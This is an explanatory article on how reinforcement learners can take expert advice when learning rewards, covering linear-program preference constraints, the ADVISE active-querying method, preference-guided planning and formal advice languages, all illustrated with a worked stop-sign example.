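The following example is constructed, and only its method comes from the paper. A car approaching a sign can enter one of two states, "stopped at the line" or "rolling over the line". From the first, the open road is four steps away, and from the second it is two. The open road is worth V, and the discount factor is 0.9. The two states then have the values

- stopped: r_stop + 0.9⁴V = r_stop + 0.656V
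- rolling: r_roll + 0.9²V = r_roll + 0.81V

With the earlier hand-set rewards of 2 for stopping and 1 for rolling, the car stops when V is 5 (5.28 for stopping, 5.05 for rolling) and rolls when V is 10 (8.56 for stopping, 9.10 for rolling). The choice switches when V is about 6.5.

The expert's rule requires the first value to be at least as high as the second. If the reward for rolling stays at 1, this means

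$$r_{\text{stop}} \ge 1 + 0.154\,V$$

| Worth of the open road, V | Smallest sufficient reward for stopping |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 2.54 |
| 20 | 4.08 |
| 40 | 7.16 |

The expert gives the same rule in every row, and the algorithm works out the number. It can also find a different number for each sign, because each state has its own reward.

How far the reward rises above this minimum depends on the weights. Suppose the demonstrator always rolls and V is 10. Increasing the reward for stopping by 1 widens the gap the expert asked for, which adds λₐ to the objective. It also reduces the demonstrator's margin, which subtracts λₜ, and increases the total size of the rewards, which subtracts 1. If λₐ is greater than λₜ + 1, the net change is always positive and the reward rises to r_max. If λₐ is smaller, the reward drops to 2.54, where stopping and rolling tie and the car might do either.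 A positive margin breaks the tie by raising the minimum, which becomes 3.04 when δ = 0.5.

### Preferences over actions, states or rewards

An expert can also rank states by their values. "Keep away from the edge of the lake" is easier to express this way than as a list of steering actions. A state preference requires every preferred state to have a higher value than every avoided one. Values are sums of rewards weighted by known counts, so the constraint is again linear. It uses the difference between two rows of B instead of the difference between two actions. In the stop-sign example, a state preference gives the same inequality as an action preference because each action leads to one state with certainty.

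Reward preferences rank the immediate rewards themselves, but giving an action a higher reward doesn't guarantee that the system will choose it. For example, rewards of 2 for stopping and 1 for rolling satisfy the requirement that stopping have the higher reward, yet the car still rolls whenever V is 10. The expert no longer has to give amounts but still has to judge each situation in isolation, which is the mistake most of the trained people in the Hungry-Thirsty study made.

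Kunapuli and colleagues compare the three kinds of advice on a 10 × 10 grid. An agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach the top right by moving north, east or north-east, and its only demonstrator moves at random. The action advice prefers north-east to north and east on each of the nine diagonal squares before the goal. The state advice prefers each diagonal square to the squares directly above it and to its right. Either set directly covers less than a tenth of the grid but leads to a sensible reward function, whereas the demonstrations alone give zeros. The state preferences separate good squares from bad ones more sharply.

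For the reward preferences, the researchers required each diagonal square to have a higher reward than the one before, by at least 0.15 r_max. The program's solution met this requirement, with the lowest possible reward at the start and the highest at the goal. But some squares on the diagonal received negative rewards, so an agent trained on these rewards would leave the diagonal and take longer to reach the goal. Rewards can range only from −r_max to r_max, a span of 2 r_max, and nine steps of 0.15 r_max use 1.35 r_max of it. With a margin above about 0.22 r_max, the program would have had no solution.

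### What the advice achieved in simulation

The main experiments used four simulated domains. In Wumpus World, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid with four deadly pits. In Sailing, it steers a boat across a lake in changing wind. Traffic Signals has two junctions, one near a highway, and in Driving, a fast car must change lanes to avoid slower ones. The researchers wrote the advice themselves.

| | Wumpus World | Sailing | Traffic Signals | Driving |
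|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 25 | 51 | 256 | 400 |
| Actions | 4 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Pieces of action advice | 8 | 23 | 45 | 37 |
| Pieces of state advice | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Pieces of reward advice | 1 | 3 | none | 2 |

Most of the advice is easy to put into words. Near a pit, the agent should avoid the moves that lead into it. At the edge of the lake, it should avoid sailing ashore, and it should prefer the middle of the lake to the edges. At the junction near the highway, traffic from the highway goes first. A car that has left the road should return to it if the nearest lane is free.

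For each domain, the researchers solved the linear program and then used value iteration, a standard algorithm that computes the best policy for given rewards. They repeated this with increasing numbers of demonstrations and averaged the results over 10 or 20 simulations. Without advice, the Wumpus World agent behaved erratically and never reached the goal in more than half of its attempts. With advice, it behaved almost optimally, and with state preferences it needed very few demonstrations. In Sailing, the agent eventually learned to sail just as well without advice, so advice mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Advice also shortened waiting times at the signals and increased the distance driven on the highway.

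State preferences worked better than action preferences in every domain except Driving, perhaps partly because of how advice is counted. A piece of action advice covers one state, so the 23 pieces in Sailing cover 45% of the lake, while a single piece of state advice can rank hundreds of states. The two pieces of state advice for the traffic signals therefore contained far more information than their number suggests.

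In Wumpus World and Driving, the researchers also tested how mistakes affect the method. They first gave no advice and replaced 15% or 30% of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. Performance suffered even at 15%. They then kept the demonstrations perfect and dropped or altered 10% of the states in the advice's preferred and avoided sets. The method performed reasonably well with missing advice but worse with incorrect advice.

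The linear program explains the difference. When a preference is missing, the program loses an inequality, but the demonstrations still provide information about the same states. An incorrect preference adds an inequality that the program must satisfy, however strongly the demonstrations contradict it, because the experiments used δ = 0 and did not allow negative ζ. The result for missing advice also depends on error-free demonstrations. The researchers did not combine noisy demonstrations with noisy advice, although a real teacher is likely to supply both.

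Advice was especially valuable for states that no demonstration had visited. A competent driver stays on the road, so the recordings contain no evidence that the learner should avoid leaving it. When the researchers gave action advice for these states, the agent did significantly better than two others that had to guess. One assumed that the demonstrator would have acted at random there, and the other picked an action at random and favoured it. Both are weak baselines, but a learner without further information has few other options.

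### One rule, many constraints

A driving instructor can say "stop at stop signs" once, but an action preference applies to only one state. Suppose each state records one of ten distances from the line, one of five speeds, and whether there is cross traffic. That makes 100 states at every sign, so a town with 50 signs would need 5,000 action preferences to express this one rule. Odom and Natarajan call this impractical in large domains, and their method groups similar states so that one answer from the expert covers many of them.

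State preferences generate inequalities differently, because the method compares every preferred state with every avoided one. In Traffic Signals, each of the eight approaches has low or high traffic. The first piece of advice prefers states with only one busy approach at each junction. If this means exactly one, there are 16 such states and 240 others, which makes 3,840 inequalities. The second piece ranks states with two busy approaches at each junction above the remaining states, and on the same reading it adds another 7,344. Kunapuli and colleagues reduced the number of inequalities by using only a random sample of the avoided states.

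The program could have kept every comparison between a preferred state and an avoided one. With one additional unknown, a threshold, it can put every preferred state above the threshold by at least the required gap and every avoided state at or below it. This is equivalent to comparing all the pairs, but takes 256 inequalities instead of 3,840 for the first piece of advice, and 240 instead of 7,344 for the second. The solver's workload is therefore a smaller obstacle than listing the states to which a rule applies.

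If a state consists of named features, a program can draw up that list. Someone writes the condition once, such as "distance to a stop line below 20 metres", and the program finds all the states that meet it. The soccer rules worked like this, and *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach. In that paper, an expert gives the preferred action and the facts that justify it, such as low oxygen in a submarine game, and the agent learns faster than from the action alone.

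The features have to include whatever the rule refers to. If the state does not record whether the wheels have come to rest, the algorithm cannot distinguish a full stop from a rolling stop, and no constraint can separate them. Somebody also has to decide what legally counts as a full stop before choosing the features. Finer descriptions take more computing resources. Five measurements with 20 levels each make 3.2 million states, and the matrix B would have about ten trillion entries. When states are continuous, one option, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is to sample many states and apply the constraints only to those.

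### The numbers that remain

Someone still has to choose λₜ, λₐ, δ and r_max, even though the expert doesn't have to supply reward values. Kunapuli and colleagues suggest that the expert can use δ to express how strictly the learner should follow each piece of advice. But δ is a difference in discounted reward, so a driver can't tell whether 0.5 is strict or lenient.

The weights varied widely between the experiments, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. The demonstrations had a weight of 1 and the advice 10 in Wumpus World, and 10 and 100 in Sailing. In Traffic Signals, the advice had a weight of 1,000 and the demonstrations 100 or 10. In Driving, the demonstrations had the larger weight, 100 against 10 for the advice. With the Driving weights, stopping and rolling would tie in the stop-sign example.

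The method seems less sensitive to these settings than agents are to rewards. On the 10 × 10 grid, with 30% noise in the demonstrations, the researchers varied both weights between 1/32 and 32. Very small weights gave useless rewards, because no reward was then worth its penalty and, with δ = 0, rewards of zero satisfy all the advice. The behaviour hardly changed for weights between 1/2 and 8. So on this grid a user could be wrong by a factor of ten and still get a good policy, whereas in the stop-sign example a reward that is off by a factor of 1.3 makes the car roll. But almost all the weights in the four main domains lie above that 1/2 to 8 range. The researchers report similar behaviour there without giving details, and they call their observations on δ very preliminary.

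More recent linear programs for learning rewards still need settings of this kind. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds people's comparisons of whole recorded behaviours as constraints. People sometimes contradict themselves, and a program that minimises its disagreement with contradictory comparisons may return rewards of zero, so the method tolerates some disagreement. Without prior knowledge of how people choose, the user sets this tolerance by starting high and lowering it until no useful reward function is left. In small simulated problems, adding comparisons to demonstrations improved the results. They improved further when the comparisons also indicated how much better one behaviour was than the other, although preferences were supposed to avoid such amounts.

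Another way to handle a flawed demonstrator is to state how flawed they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use several imperfect demonstrators and keep only the reward functions under which each one's return is within a declared limit of the best possible. They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew just one, and measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned rewards. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while a standard method's dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. Many imperfect demonstrators can therefore replace a good one if they know different things, and nobody has to write any rules. But someone has to declare the limits or tune them by trial and error, and a driver who knows exactly what is wrong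 with rolling through stop signs may have no idea what share of the achievable return the habit loses.

### Does the trained system follow the rule?

The constraints apply to values under the demonstrator's policy because using that policy makes the problem linear. After learning the rewards, the method discards that policy and computes the best one for those rewards. The values can then change, which can change the order of the actions.

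This can happen in the stop-sign example. Suppose V, the value of the road ahead, is 10 when the car drives as the demonstrator does, and the program has set the reward for stopping to 3. Stopping is then worth 9.56 and rolling 9.10, so the advice is satisfied. Value iteration then finds a better route, on which the road ahead is worth 20. Stopping is now worth 3 + 0.656 × 20 = 16.12 and rolling 1 + 0.81 × 20 = 17.20, so the trained car rolls through the sign.

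If the demonstrator's policy is already the best one for the learned rewards, the values don't change and the advice holds. But if the demonstrator breaks the rule, that policy can be the best one only if the forbidden action ties with the preferred one, so the guarantee is weakest where the expert wanted to correct a bad habit. A large gap between the two actions offers some protection. With a reward of 5 for stopping, the road ahead would have to be worth more than 26 before the car rolled. In the four simulated domains, the trained agents generally performed well on goals reached, waiting time and distance, but Kunapuli and colleagues did not report how often the final policies took an action that the advice had ruled out. That would be simple to check, because the policy specifies an action for every advised state.

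A linear program can guarantee the final behaviour if its constraints compare whole policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a method in which a designer lists the acceptable policies. The program computes how often each of these policies visits every state. It then looks for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return, and a higher return than any unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in a single action. If such rewards exist, any policy that is optimal under them is acceptable. Otherwise, the program reports that the task is impossible to express.

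This guarantee requires much more than a rule. "Stop at stop signs" doesn't specify what to do anywhere else. If there are 20 other states with two possible actions each, more than a million complete policies obey the rule. Some of them stop correctly and then drive in circles, so the designer would also have to decide which policies are good driving. The method also needs an exact model of the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them.

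Some instructions cannot be turned into rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then so are policies that mix the two, which the instruction forbids. A rule for stop signs avoids this problem because it can be applied to each state separately. An instruction telling a nursing robot to begin with either arm and then keep to the same one would have this problem unless the state included which arm came first.

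## Who works out which advice is needed?

Somebody has to decide where the learner needs advice before a linear program can turn "prefer braking to accelerating" into inequalities. Kunapuli and colleagues leave this to the expert, who writes down all the advice before learning starts. Odom and Natarajan object that someone who knows the task well usually doesn't know what the learner is missing. An instructor advising a car may well begin with braking at red lights, which is correct but useless advice if the recordings already contain hundreds of examples of it. The time would have been better spent on a junction where the recordings conflict, but the instructor has no way of knowing that.

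Odom and Natarajan's answer is ADVISE, an algorithm that chooses the situations and leaves only the answers to the expert.

### Asking for a label or for advice

The idea comes from *active learning*, in which an algorithm selects examples for a person to label, typically those on which its predictions are least certain. In driving, it might request the right action for the yellow light at Seventh Avenue and Broadway, and the person would reply with a label, which gives one action for that one situation. ADVISE would request advice about yellow lights at any intersection, and the person would reply with a preference, which can leave actions such as steering unsorted.

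The more general a question is, the harder it is to find one answer that fits every case it covers. *Asking Generalized Queries to Domain Experts to Improve Learning* (Du and Ling, 2010) gives a medical example. A traditional active learner would ask whether one particular patient has osteoarthritis and list all 30 recorded attributes, including the patient's name. Du and Ling would rather ask whether people over 50 with knee pain are likely to have it. A doctor might answer yes with a probability of 90%, but if the question mentions only age, the figure might drop to 60%.

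In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) tested specific and general questions with eighteen people, who taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda, and then answered its questions. For the cereal, the robot made a pouring movement and asked whether it could pour like that (a label question). For the soda, it asked general questions, such as whether it could pour from different heights. For the salad, it asked for more demonstrations. Thirteen people thought the general questions were the smartest. Ten found the label questions easiest to answer, although the differences in ease could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

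Participants took 7.2 seconds on average to answer a general question and 3.3 seconds to answer a label question. Excluding the few people who needed a question repeated, the average for general questions was 4.1 seconds. One participant could not answer the question about heights with yes or no because "it depended". The robot always asked general questions about soda and label questions about cereal, so the tasks may account for some of the difference in answer times.

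### How ADVISE chooses a question

ADVISE starts by learning a policy from the demonstrations alone. It then calculates how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, and clusters states with similar proportions using a standard method called k-means. Odom and Natarajan assume that people make the same mistake in the same kind of situation, like the driver who rolls through most stop signs. The states where a mistake occurs should then fall into one cluster, so a single answer can correct it in all of them.

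The next step is to score each state s by its uncertainty:

$$U(s) = w_p\,F(s) + (1 - w_p)\,G(s)$$

F measures how mixed the demonstrator's actions are in that state, G measures how undecided the learned policy is, and the weight w_p sets their relative importance. Both are *entropies*. An entropy is zero if one action is certain and highest if all actions are equally likely. For the demonstrations it is

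$$F(s) = -\sum_a P_s(a)\,\log P_s(a)$$

where P_s(a) is the share of visits to state s in which the demonstrator took action a. Suppose the recordings include ten approaches to a yellow light. The driver braked in five of them, accelerated in four and steered in one. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is

$$F = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1.32 + 0.1 \times 3.32 = 1.36$$

The maximum entropy for three actions is 1.58, so these recordings give the learner little guidance. If the driver had braked nine times and accelerated once, the entropy would be only 0.47.

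For the policy, ADVISE first converts action values into probabilities:

$$p(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

In the earlier stop-sign example, rolling was worth 9.10 and stopping 8.56. This gives a 63% probability of rolling and 37% of stopping, with an entropy of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1 for two actions. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the best policy would not change, but the entropy would drop to 0.04. G therefore also depends on the scale of the rewards, which the user sets through the cap r_max.

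Odom and Natarajan measure uncertainty about the policy rather than the rewards, because a learner can be very uncertain about a state's rewards and still have a clear best action there.

ADVISE then combines the scores of the states in each cluster. The paper defines the combined score as the average, but its printed algorithm uses the sum. This choice can change which cluster ADVISE asks about. Suppose one cluster has 40 states with an uncertainty of 0.5 each, and another has 5 states with 1.3 each. The average favours the small cluster, while the sum favours the large one (20 against 6.5), where one answer would cover more states.

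The expert answers with preferred and avoided actions for the whole cluster, and these become constraints for every state in it. In one of the paper's examples, the demonstrator makes mistakes in three squares of a grid. The advice for those squares is to prefer moving right and avoid moving up, down or left, which adds nine inequalities to the linear program. ADVISE then learns new rewards and a new policy, recalculates the scores and asks the next question. The clusters and the demonstration entropies stay the same, so only the policy entropies can change the order of the questions. The process stops after a fixed number of questions because ADVISE cannot determine when it has enough advice.

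### Results with a simulated expert

Odom and Natarajan tested ADVISE on versions of Wumpus World, Sailing and Traffic Signals, three of the simulated domains from the 2013 work. The demonstrator acted badly in particular states and took a random action about 10% of the time, so that the recordings covered the whole domain. The researchers compared ADVISE with learning from demonstrations alone, with advice on single uncertain states, and with advice on randomly chosen states. ADVISE did best in all three domains and improved much faster than the version with advice on single states. More advice on random states did not bring a similar improvement.

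Odom and Natarajan also tried ADVISE on a small drone that had to visit three corners of a room in order and reach its final position before the battery ran out. The controls were imprecise, and 40% of the demonstrations were noisy. Demonstrations alone were not enough to learn a reasonable policy, and clustered advice guided the drone more reliably. They call this a proof of concept and did not include the other two kinds of advice in the comparison.

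A two-page version of the work from 2015 gives less favourable figures. It had no clusters, so the expert advised on individual states of Wumpus World. Odom and Natarajan report the share of games that the agent won:

| Pieces of advice | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain states | 0% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Random states | 3.0% | 1.0% | 9.7% | 9.9% |

Demonstrations alone won 0.8% of games. Choosing states by uncertainty was worse than choosing them at random for up to five pieces of advice, but clearly better at ten. Ten states would be 40% of the 25-square grid in the later paper, so an expert with little time might have gained nothing from choosing by uncertainty.

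ADVISE also depends on how well its clusters fit the task. Odom and Natarajan measured the share of states clustered with others that needed similar actions. It was 94.2% in Wumpus World, 91.3% in Sailing and 69.6% in Traffic Signals, so about 78 of the 256 traffic states were in clusters where most other states needed something different. The share rises as clusters get smaller and reaches 100% when every state has its own cluster, but general questions then have no advantage. The researchers also started with ideal clusters for Wumpus World and Sailing and moved some states into the wrong ones, where those states received the wrong advice. Performance fell as the clusters got worse.

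The advising expert in these experiments was simulated and always correct. When the states in a cluster needed different actions, it preferred the actions that were best in the most states. *Few-Shot Induction of Generalized Logical Concepts via Human Guidance* is closer to real use because people chose among constraints that the learner proposed, and the researchers did nothing to ensure that the people chose well. The learner still needed fewer examples than without guidance.

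Odom and Natarajan conclude that clustered advice saves experts a significant amount of time, but they counted questions and did not measure time or effort. A question about 40 states counts the same as a question about one. It is also unclear how a driver would understand a question about a cluster, because k-means produces a list of states without a description. Somebody would have to notice that states 12, 13 and 87 are all yellow lights. Robots in user studies from 2026, by contrast, name what is uncertain.

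### Is it better to ask than to let experts volunteer?

The ADVISE experiments included no comparison with an expert who gives all the advice in advance, so they don't test the objection that Odom and Natarajan started from. *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018), which Odom and Natarajan co-wrote, makes this comparison for automated planning. The planner divides a task such as building a house into smaller tasks. If the entropy over the possible ways of dividing it exceeds 0.5, the planner asks the expert which ones to prefer or avoid.

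In all 12 test domains, the planner that asked for preferences solved more problems within ten minutes than the one that received them in advance, and it found shorter plans. Preferences that the planner requested changed its decision in 86.9% of the cases where they applied, compared with 77.2% for those the expert volunteered. Volunteered preferences also applied at least 20% less often, partly because some concerned situations that the planner never reached.

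The gap was widest in the card game Freecell, at 91.9% against 70.6%. But one rule volunteered there, to prefer moves that immediately finish a card, led to shorter plans even though it changed only a few decisions. Das and colleagues say that Freecell and the Towers of Hanoi puzzle are intuitive enough for people to come up with good rules in advance after a little practice. They found this much harder in other domains, where an expert can't imagine every situation that may come up. The researchers played the expert themselves and knew how the planner worked, so we can't tell from the study how often a nurse or a driver would volunteer something obvious.

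### The driver who always rolls through

ADVISE looks for states where the demonstrator is inconsistent, but bad habits are consistent. If a driver rolls through every stop sign, the regularity that makes clustering useful also makes it unlikely that ADVISE will ask about stop signs. The following entropies assume ten recorded visits and three possible actions in each state:

| Recorded actions | Entropy | Entropy with smoothing |
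|---|---|---|
| Yellow light: 5 brake, 4 accelerate, 1 steer | 1.36 | 1.46 |
| Stop sign: 5 full stops, 5 rolling stops | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Stop sign: 10 full stops | 0 | 0.77 |
| Stop sign: 10 rolling stops | 0 | 0.77 |
| A state with no visits | undefined | 1.58 |

Odom and Natarajan suggest smoothing, which adds one imaginary record of each action, because some states may have no visits. The careful driver and the careless one receive the same score. After 100 rolling stops, the smoothed entropy is 0.16, so ADVISE becomes less likely to request advice about the habit as evidence of it accumulates.

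The learned policy's entropy could still flag the stop sign, but the linear program selects rewards that make the demonstrator's actions much better than the alternatives, so the policy will tend to favour rolling as clearly as the driver does.

Clustering may cause another problem because it uses only the demonstrator's actions. A driver who keeps rolling at stop signs takes the same action there as on the open road, where it is correct. If both kinds of state end up in one cluster and most of them are open road, the simulated expert would advise the car to keep rolling, which would reinforce the mistake. Odom and Natarajan point out that information about the states would be easy to add to the clustering. A feature that records stop signs would help to separate the two kinds of state.

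A correct answer might not be enough either, because stopping and rolling could tie again with the weights used in the experiments, which were 1,000 for demonstrations and 500 for advice.

It is unclear whether the experiments included habits of this kind. The demonstrator chose suboptimal actions in certain states, but the paper doesn't specify whether it chose the same wrong action every time. In the 2015 test, the demonstrator acted randomly in two key states. Random actions produce high entropy, so they are the easiest kind of mistake for the method to find. Odom and Natarajan acknowledge that the regions where the demonstrator acts badly are "very difficult to capture correctly", but they take the good results in Sailing and Traffic Signals as a sign that ADVISE finds them.

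A theoretical result gives reason to doubt that a better score computed from the recordings alone would solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The driver at the stop sign may want to save time and be good at it, or may want to stop fully and fail every time. More recordings can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict the same driving.

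Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some of the simplest ones are absurd, such as a person who wants exactly whatever they happen to do. This part of the argument is less formal, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions from outside the observed behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) builds in such assumptions by modelling false beliefs and a particular form of inconsistency over time. This can reveal a preference that someone repeatedly fails to act on, if the cause is one of the modelled biases.

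An expert's rule is also information from outside the recordings, but the learner has to obtain it where the recordings give no sign of a problem. It can do this by asking questions even where it is confident. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that has seen only black dogs and white or brown cats, and then confidently classifies a white dog as a cat. Active learning can't find such errors, because it asks only about uncertain cases. The paper's method groups confident predictions by similar features and checks at least one case from every group before concentrating on groups with many errors. A car that did this would eventually ask about stop signs, if its features include them. The method also gives a short description of each group, which k-means doesn't. But the expert has to answer at least one question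 per group, and most answers may only confirm what the learner already does.

Another approach is to have someone watch the learner. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) considers a car trained in a simulator without ambulances, which confidently keeps driving when it meets a real one. Its method uses corrections or demonstrations to learn where such errors are likely. A single correction is enough to mark a situation as dangerous, but even many approvals don't prove that it is safe. Demonstrations reveal a problem only where the person and the car act differently. If the car learned its rolling stops from the driver giving the demonstrations, they wouldn't reveal the problem, so someone who knows the rule would have to watch the car and object.

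Several later methods choose their questions more carefully than ADVISE but would probably miss the same habit. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) asks about states where the learned policy might perform much worse than the expert. If it estimates that loss from the driver's own recordings, a rolling stop will look harmless. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks the expert to demonstrate from the starting states that would provide the most information about the reward, but a driver with the habit would roll through again. In *APRICOT* (2024), a language model proposes several preferences that could explain a user's demonstrations, and the system asks the question that best distinguishes them. This works only if the true preference, or one that leads to the same plan, is among the proposals.

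Whom the learner asks also matters. Odom and Natarajan allow the adviser and the demonstrator to be different people. A driver who thinks rolling stops are acceptable will defend them if asked, while an instructor who has watched hundreds of student drivers knows the habit and would probably mention it unprompted. Volunteered advice can therefore correct mistakes that would not prompt a question from ADVISE. A learner could accept such advice first and save its questions for places where the recordings conflict, but neither Odom and Natarajan nor Das and colleagues tested that combination.

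## How are an expert's words translated into a form the learner can use?

A learner cannot compute directly with an expert's sentence, whether the expert volunteered a rule or answered a question. A person or a program has to connect words such as "near" and "stop" to quantities in the state, then decide whether the rule changes the rewards, the action values, the policy or the set of available actions. Najar and Chetouani sort advice methods by which of these the advice changes. That choice largely determines whether later learning can override the rule. Overriding it helps if the advice was poor and does harm if the advice was right and the rewards were wrong.

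### Rules in a formal language

In the earliest methods, the adviser did most of the translating. Maclin and Shavlik gave their observer a simple programming language with if-then rules and loops. A lecture from Kansas State University (2000) reproduces some of their advice for a video game: if an enemy is near and to the west, and an obstacle is near and to the north, move east and then north. A stop rule in this style would be "IF a stop sign is near AND it is ahead AND the car has not stopped THEN brake". A compiler translates terms such as "near", so somebody has to define them for each task.

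The rule then becomes part of the neural network that estimates how useful each action is. In such a network, a rule can be a unit that switches on only when all its conditions hold. Suppose each of the three conditions adds 4 to the unit's input, and the unit switches on when its input exceeds 10. The input reaches 12 when all three conditions hold, but only 8 when two do. When the unit is on, it raises the estimate for braking. Later training can change these weights like any others, so the rule is only a starting point. Maclin and Shavlik found that giving more advice during training brought further gains, and that their method worked better than a naive way of using advice.

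In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004), Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues wanted to let the adviser write in English. They worked with simulated soccer, where a coaching competition already used a formal language called CLANG. They took 500 CLANG statements from competing teams, wrote an English version of each, and trained a program to translate the English back into CLANG. The program replaces one phrase at a time. In "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", it first turns "player 2 has the ball" into a formal condition and "pass to player 10" into a formal action. Then it attaches the action to player 2 and joins the condition and action into a rule.

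The program translated about a third of new sentences perfectly and got most of the others mostly right, though a mostly right translation may still have the wrong player number or lack a "not". The test was also easier than real coaching, because the researchers had written every English sentence from a formal statement, so an exact translation always existed. A coach's own sentences may contain ideas that CLANG cannot express.

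Kuhlmann and colleagues separately tested how formal advice affects a learner. Three players tried to keep the ball from two opponents and received a constant reward for each step they kept it, so an action's value estimated how long they would keep the ball. Whenever a rule's condition held, the program added 2.0 to the value of an action the rule recommended, or subtracted 2.0 from the value of an action it advised against.

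In the first stop-sign example, with a reward of 20 for arriving, stopping was worth 16.58 and rolling 17.20, so the car rolled. A bonus of 2.0 raises the value of stopping to 18.58, and the car stops. But the learner keeps adjusting its own estimate until the estimate plus the bonus matches the returns it gets. Its estimate for stopping falls to 14.58, which brings the total back to 16.58, and the car rolls through again. Kuhlmann and colleagues count this ability to "unlearn" advice as an advantage, and it is one in their soccer task, because the reward there measures exactly what the team wants. But a stop rule often has to correct the rewards, and then this method would gradually remove it.

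Kuhlmann and colleagues thought of four rules while watching the players and tested each in five training runs. A rule to hold the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres helped consistently, as did a rule to pass to a teammate in a part of the field without opponents. A rule to pass when the path to a teammate was clear helped less, and a rule against passing along the edges had no consistent effect. Combining several rules still worked better than giving no advice, but typically worse than using a single rule. The researchers suspect that rules recommending different actions in the same situation cancelled each other out.

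Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023), in *RLang*, designed a language for more than recommended actions. A program in RLang can name features of the state, propose a policy, forbid actions, predict an action's effects or specify rewards. It can be incomplete, and the learner then has to fill in the rest. A first attempt at the stop rule might be:

```
Factor distance := S[4]
Factor has_stopped := S[6]
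Proposition must_stop := 1 >= distance and has_stopped == 0
ActionRestriction full_stop:
    if must_stop:
        Restrict accelerate
```

This forbids the car from accelerating within a metre of the line until it has stopped. It doesn't fully capture the rule, because the car can still coast over the line without stopping, so the program would have to forbid coasting as well. Unlike a bonus of 2.0, a restriction cannot be unlearned, provided the learning algorithm supports restrictions.

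The writer also has to know that, counting from 0, number 5 in the state is the distance to the line and number 7 records whether the car has stopped. If one of these positions is wrong, the program may still run, but it will restrict the car based on some other quantity. RLang lets an engineer define terms in a separate vocabulary file, perhaps with an image classifier that recognises stop signs, and the expert can then use them by name. In a simplified version of the game Minecraft, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues described seven subtasks, four of them only by when they begin and end. A learner with this program solved the crafting task, while a standard learner without it did far worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the advice, because only the first learner divided the task into subtasks.

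A full stop also involves an order of events, since the car has to stop before it crosses. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, can express this directly:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{approach} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{cross}\;\,\mathbf{W}\;\,\text{stopped})\big)$$

G means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and W means "until". The formula therefore means that whenever the car approaches a stop sign, it does not cross the line until it has stopped. W is a weak "until", so the car does not have to stop if it never crosses the line, for example because it turns into a driveway. A program can convert the formula into a machine with three modes, in which the car does not have to stop, still has to stop or has broken the rule. If the state includes the current mode, the learner has the memory it needs to follow the rule. A designer can then penalise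 the third mode or block the car from crossing while it still has to stop.

The three terms in the formula need as much care as the formula itself. "Approach" must be true only at the moment the car comes within, say, 20 metres of the sign. If it is true throughout those 20 metres, every step creates a new duty to stop, so a car that stops a little early and creeps forward must stop again before it may cross. A driver reading the formula would be unlikely to notice this mistake. Research on rewards in this form has done little to help such a person. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that it has concentrated on learning faster from a known structure rather than on how people could specify one.

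### Advice with a degree of certainty

Experts are often only fairly sure of their advice, which a formal rule can't express because it either applies or doesn't. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) let the adviser rate states from −2 to +2 and combine each rating with a degree of uncertainty. Their example is a car crossing a frozen lake, divided into a grid with holes in some cells. The adviser writes "[1,1], −2" to warn of a hole in cell [1,1].

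The method converts each rating into an *opinion* made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which always add up to 1. With an uncertainty of 0.5, the warning about the hole becomes b = 0, d = 0.5 and u = 0.5. A rating of +1 is three quarters of the way up the scale, so three quarters of what remains after subtracting uncertainty from 1 goes to belief.

Before training, the car chooses each of four directions with a probability of 0.25. The method treats this probability as an opinion without uncertainty, with b = 0.25 and d = 0.75. It then combines the two opinions about moving into the hole:

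- agreement: b₁u₂ + b₂u₁ + b₁b₂ = 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.125
- conflict: b₁d₂ + b₂d₁ = 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125
- new probability: 0.125 / (1 − 0.125) = 0.143

The other three probabilities are still 0.25, so the four add up to 0.893. Dividing each by this total gives the car a probability of 0.16 of moving into the hole and 0.28 of moving in each other direction. Training starts from this altered policy, so experience can still change it.

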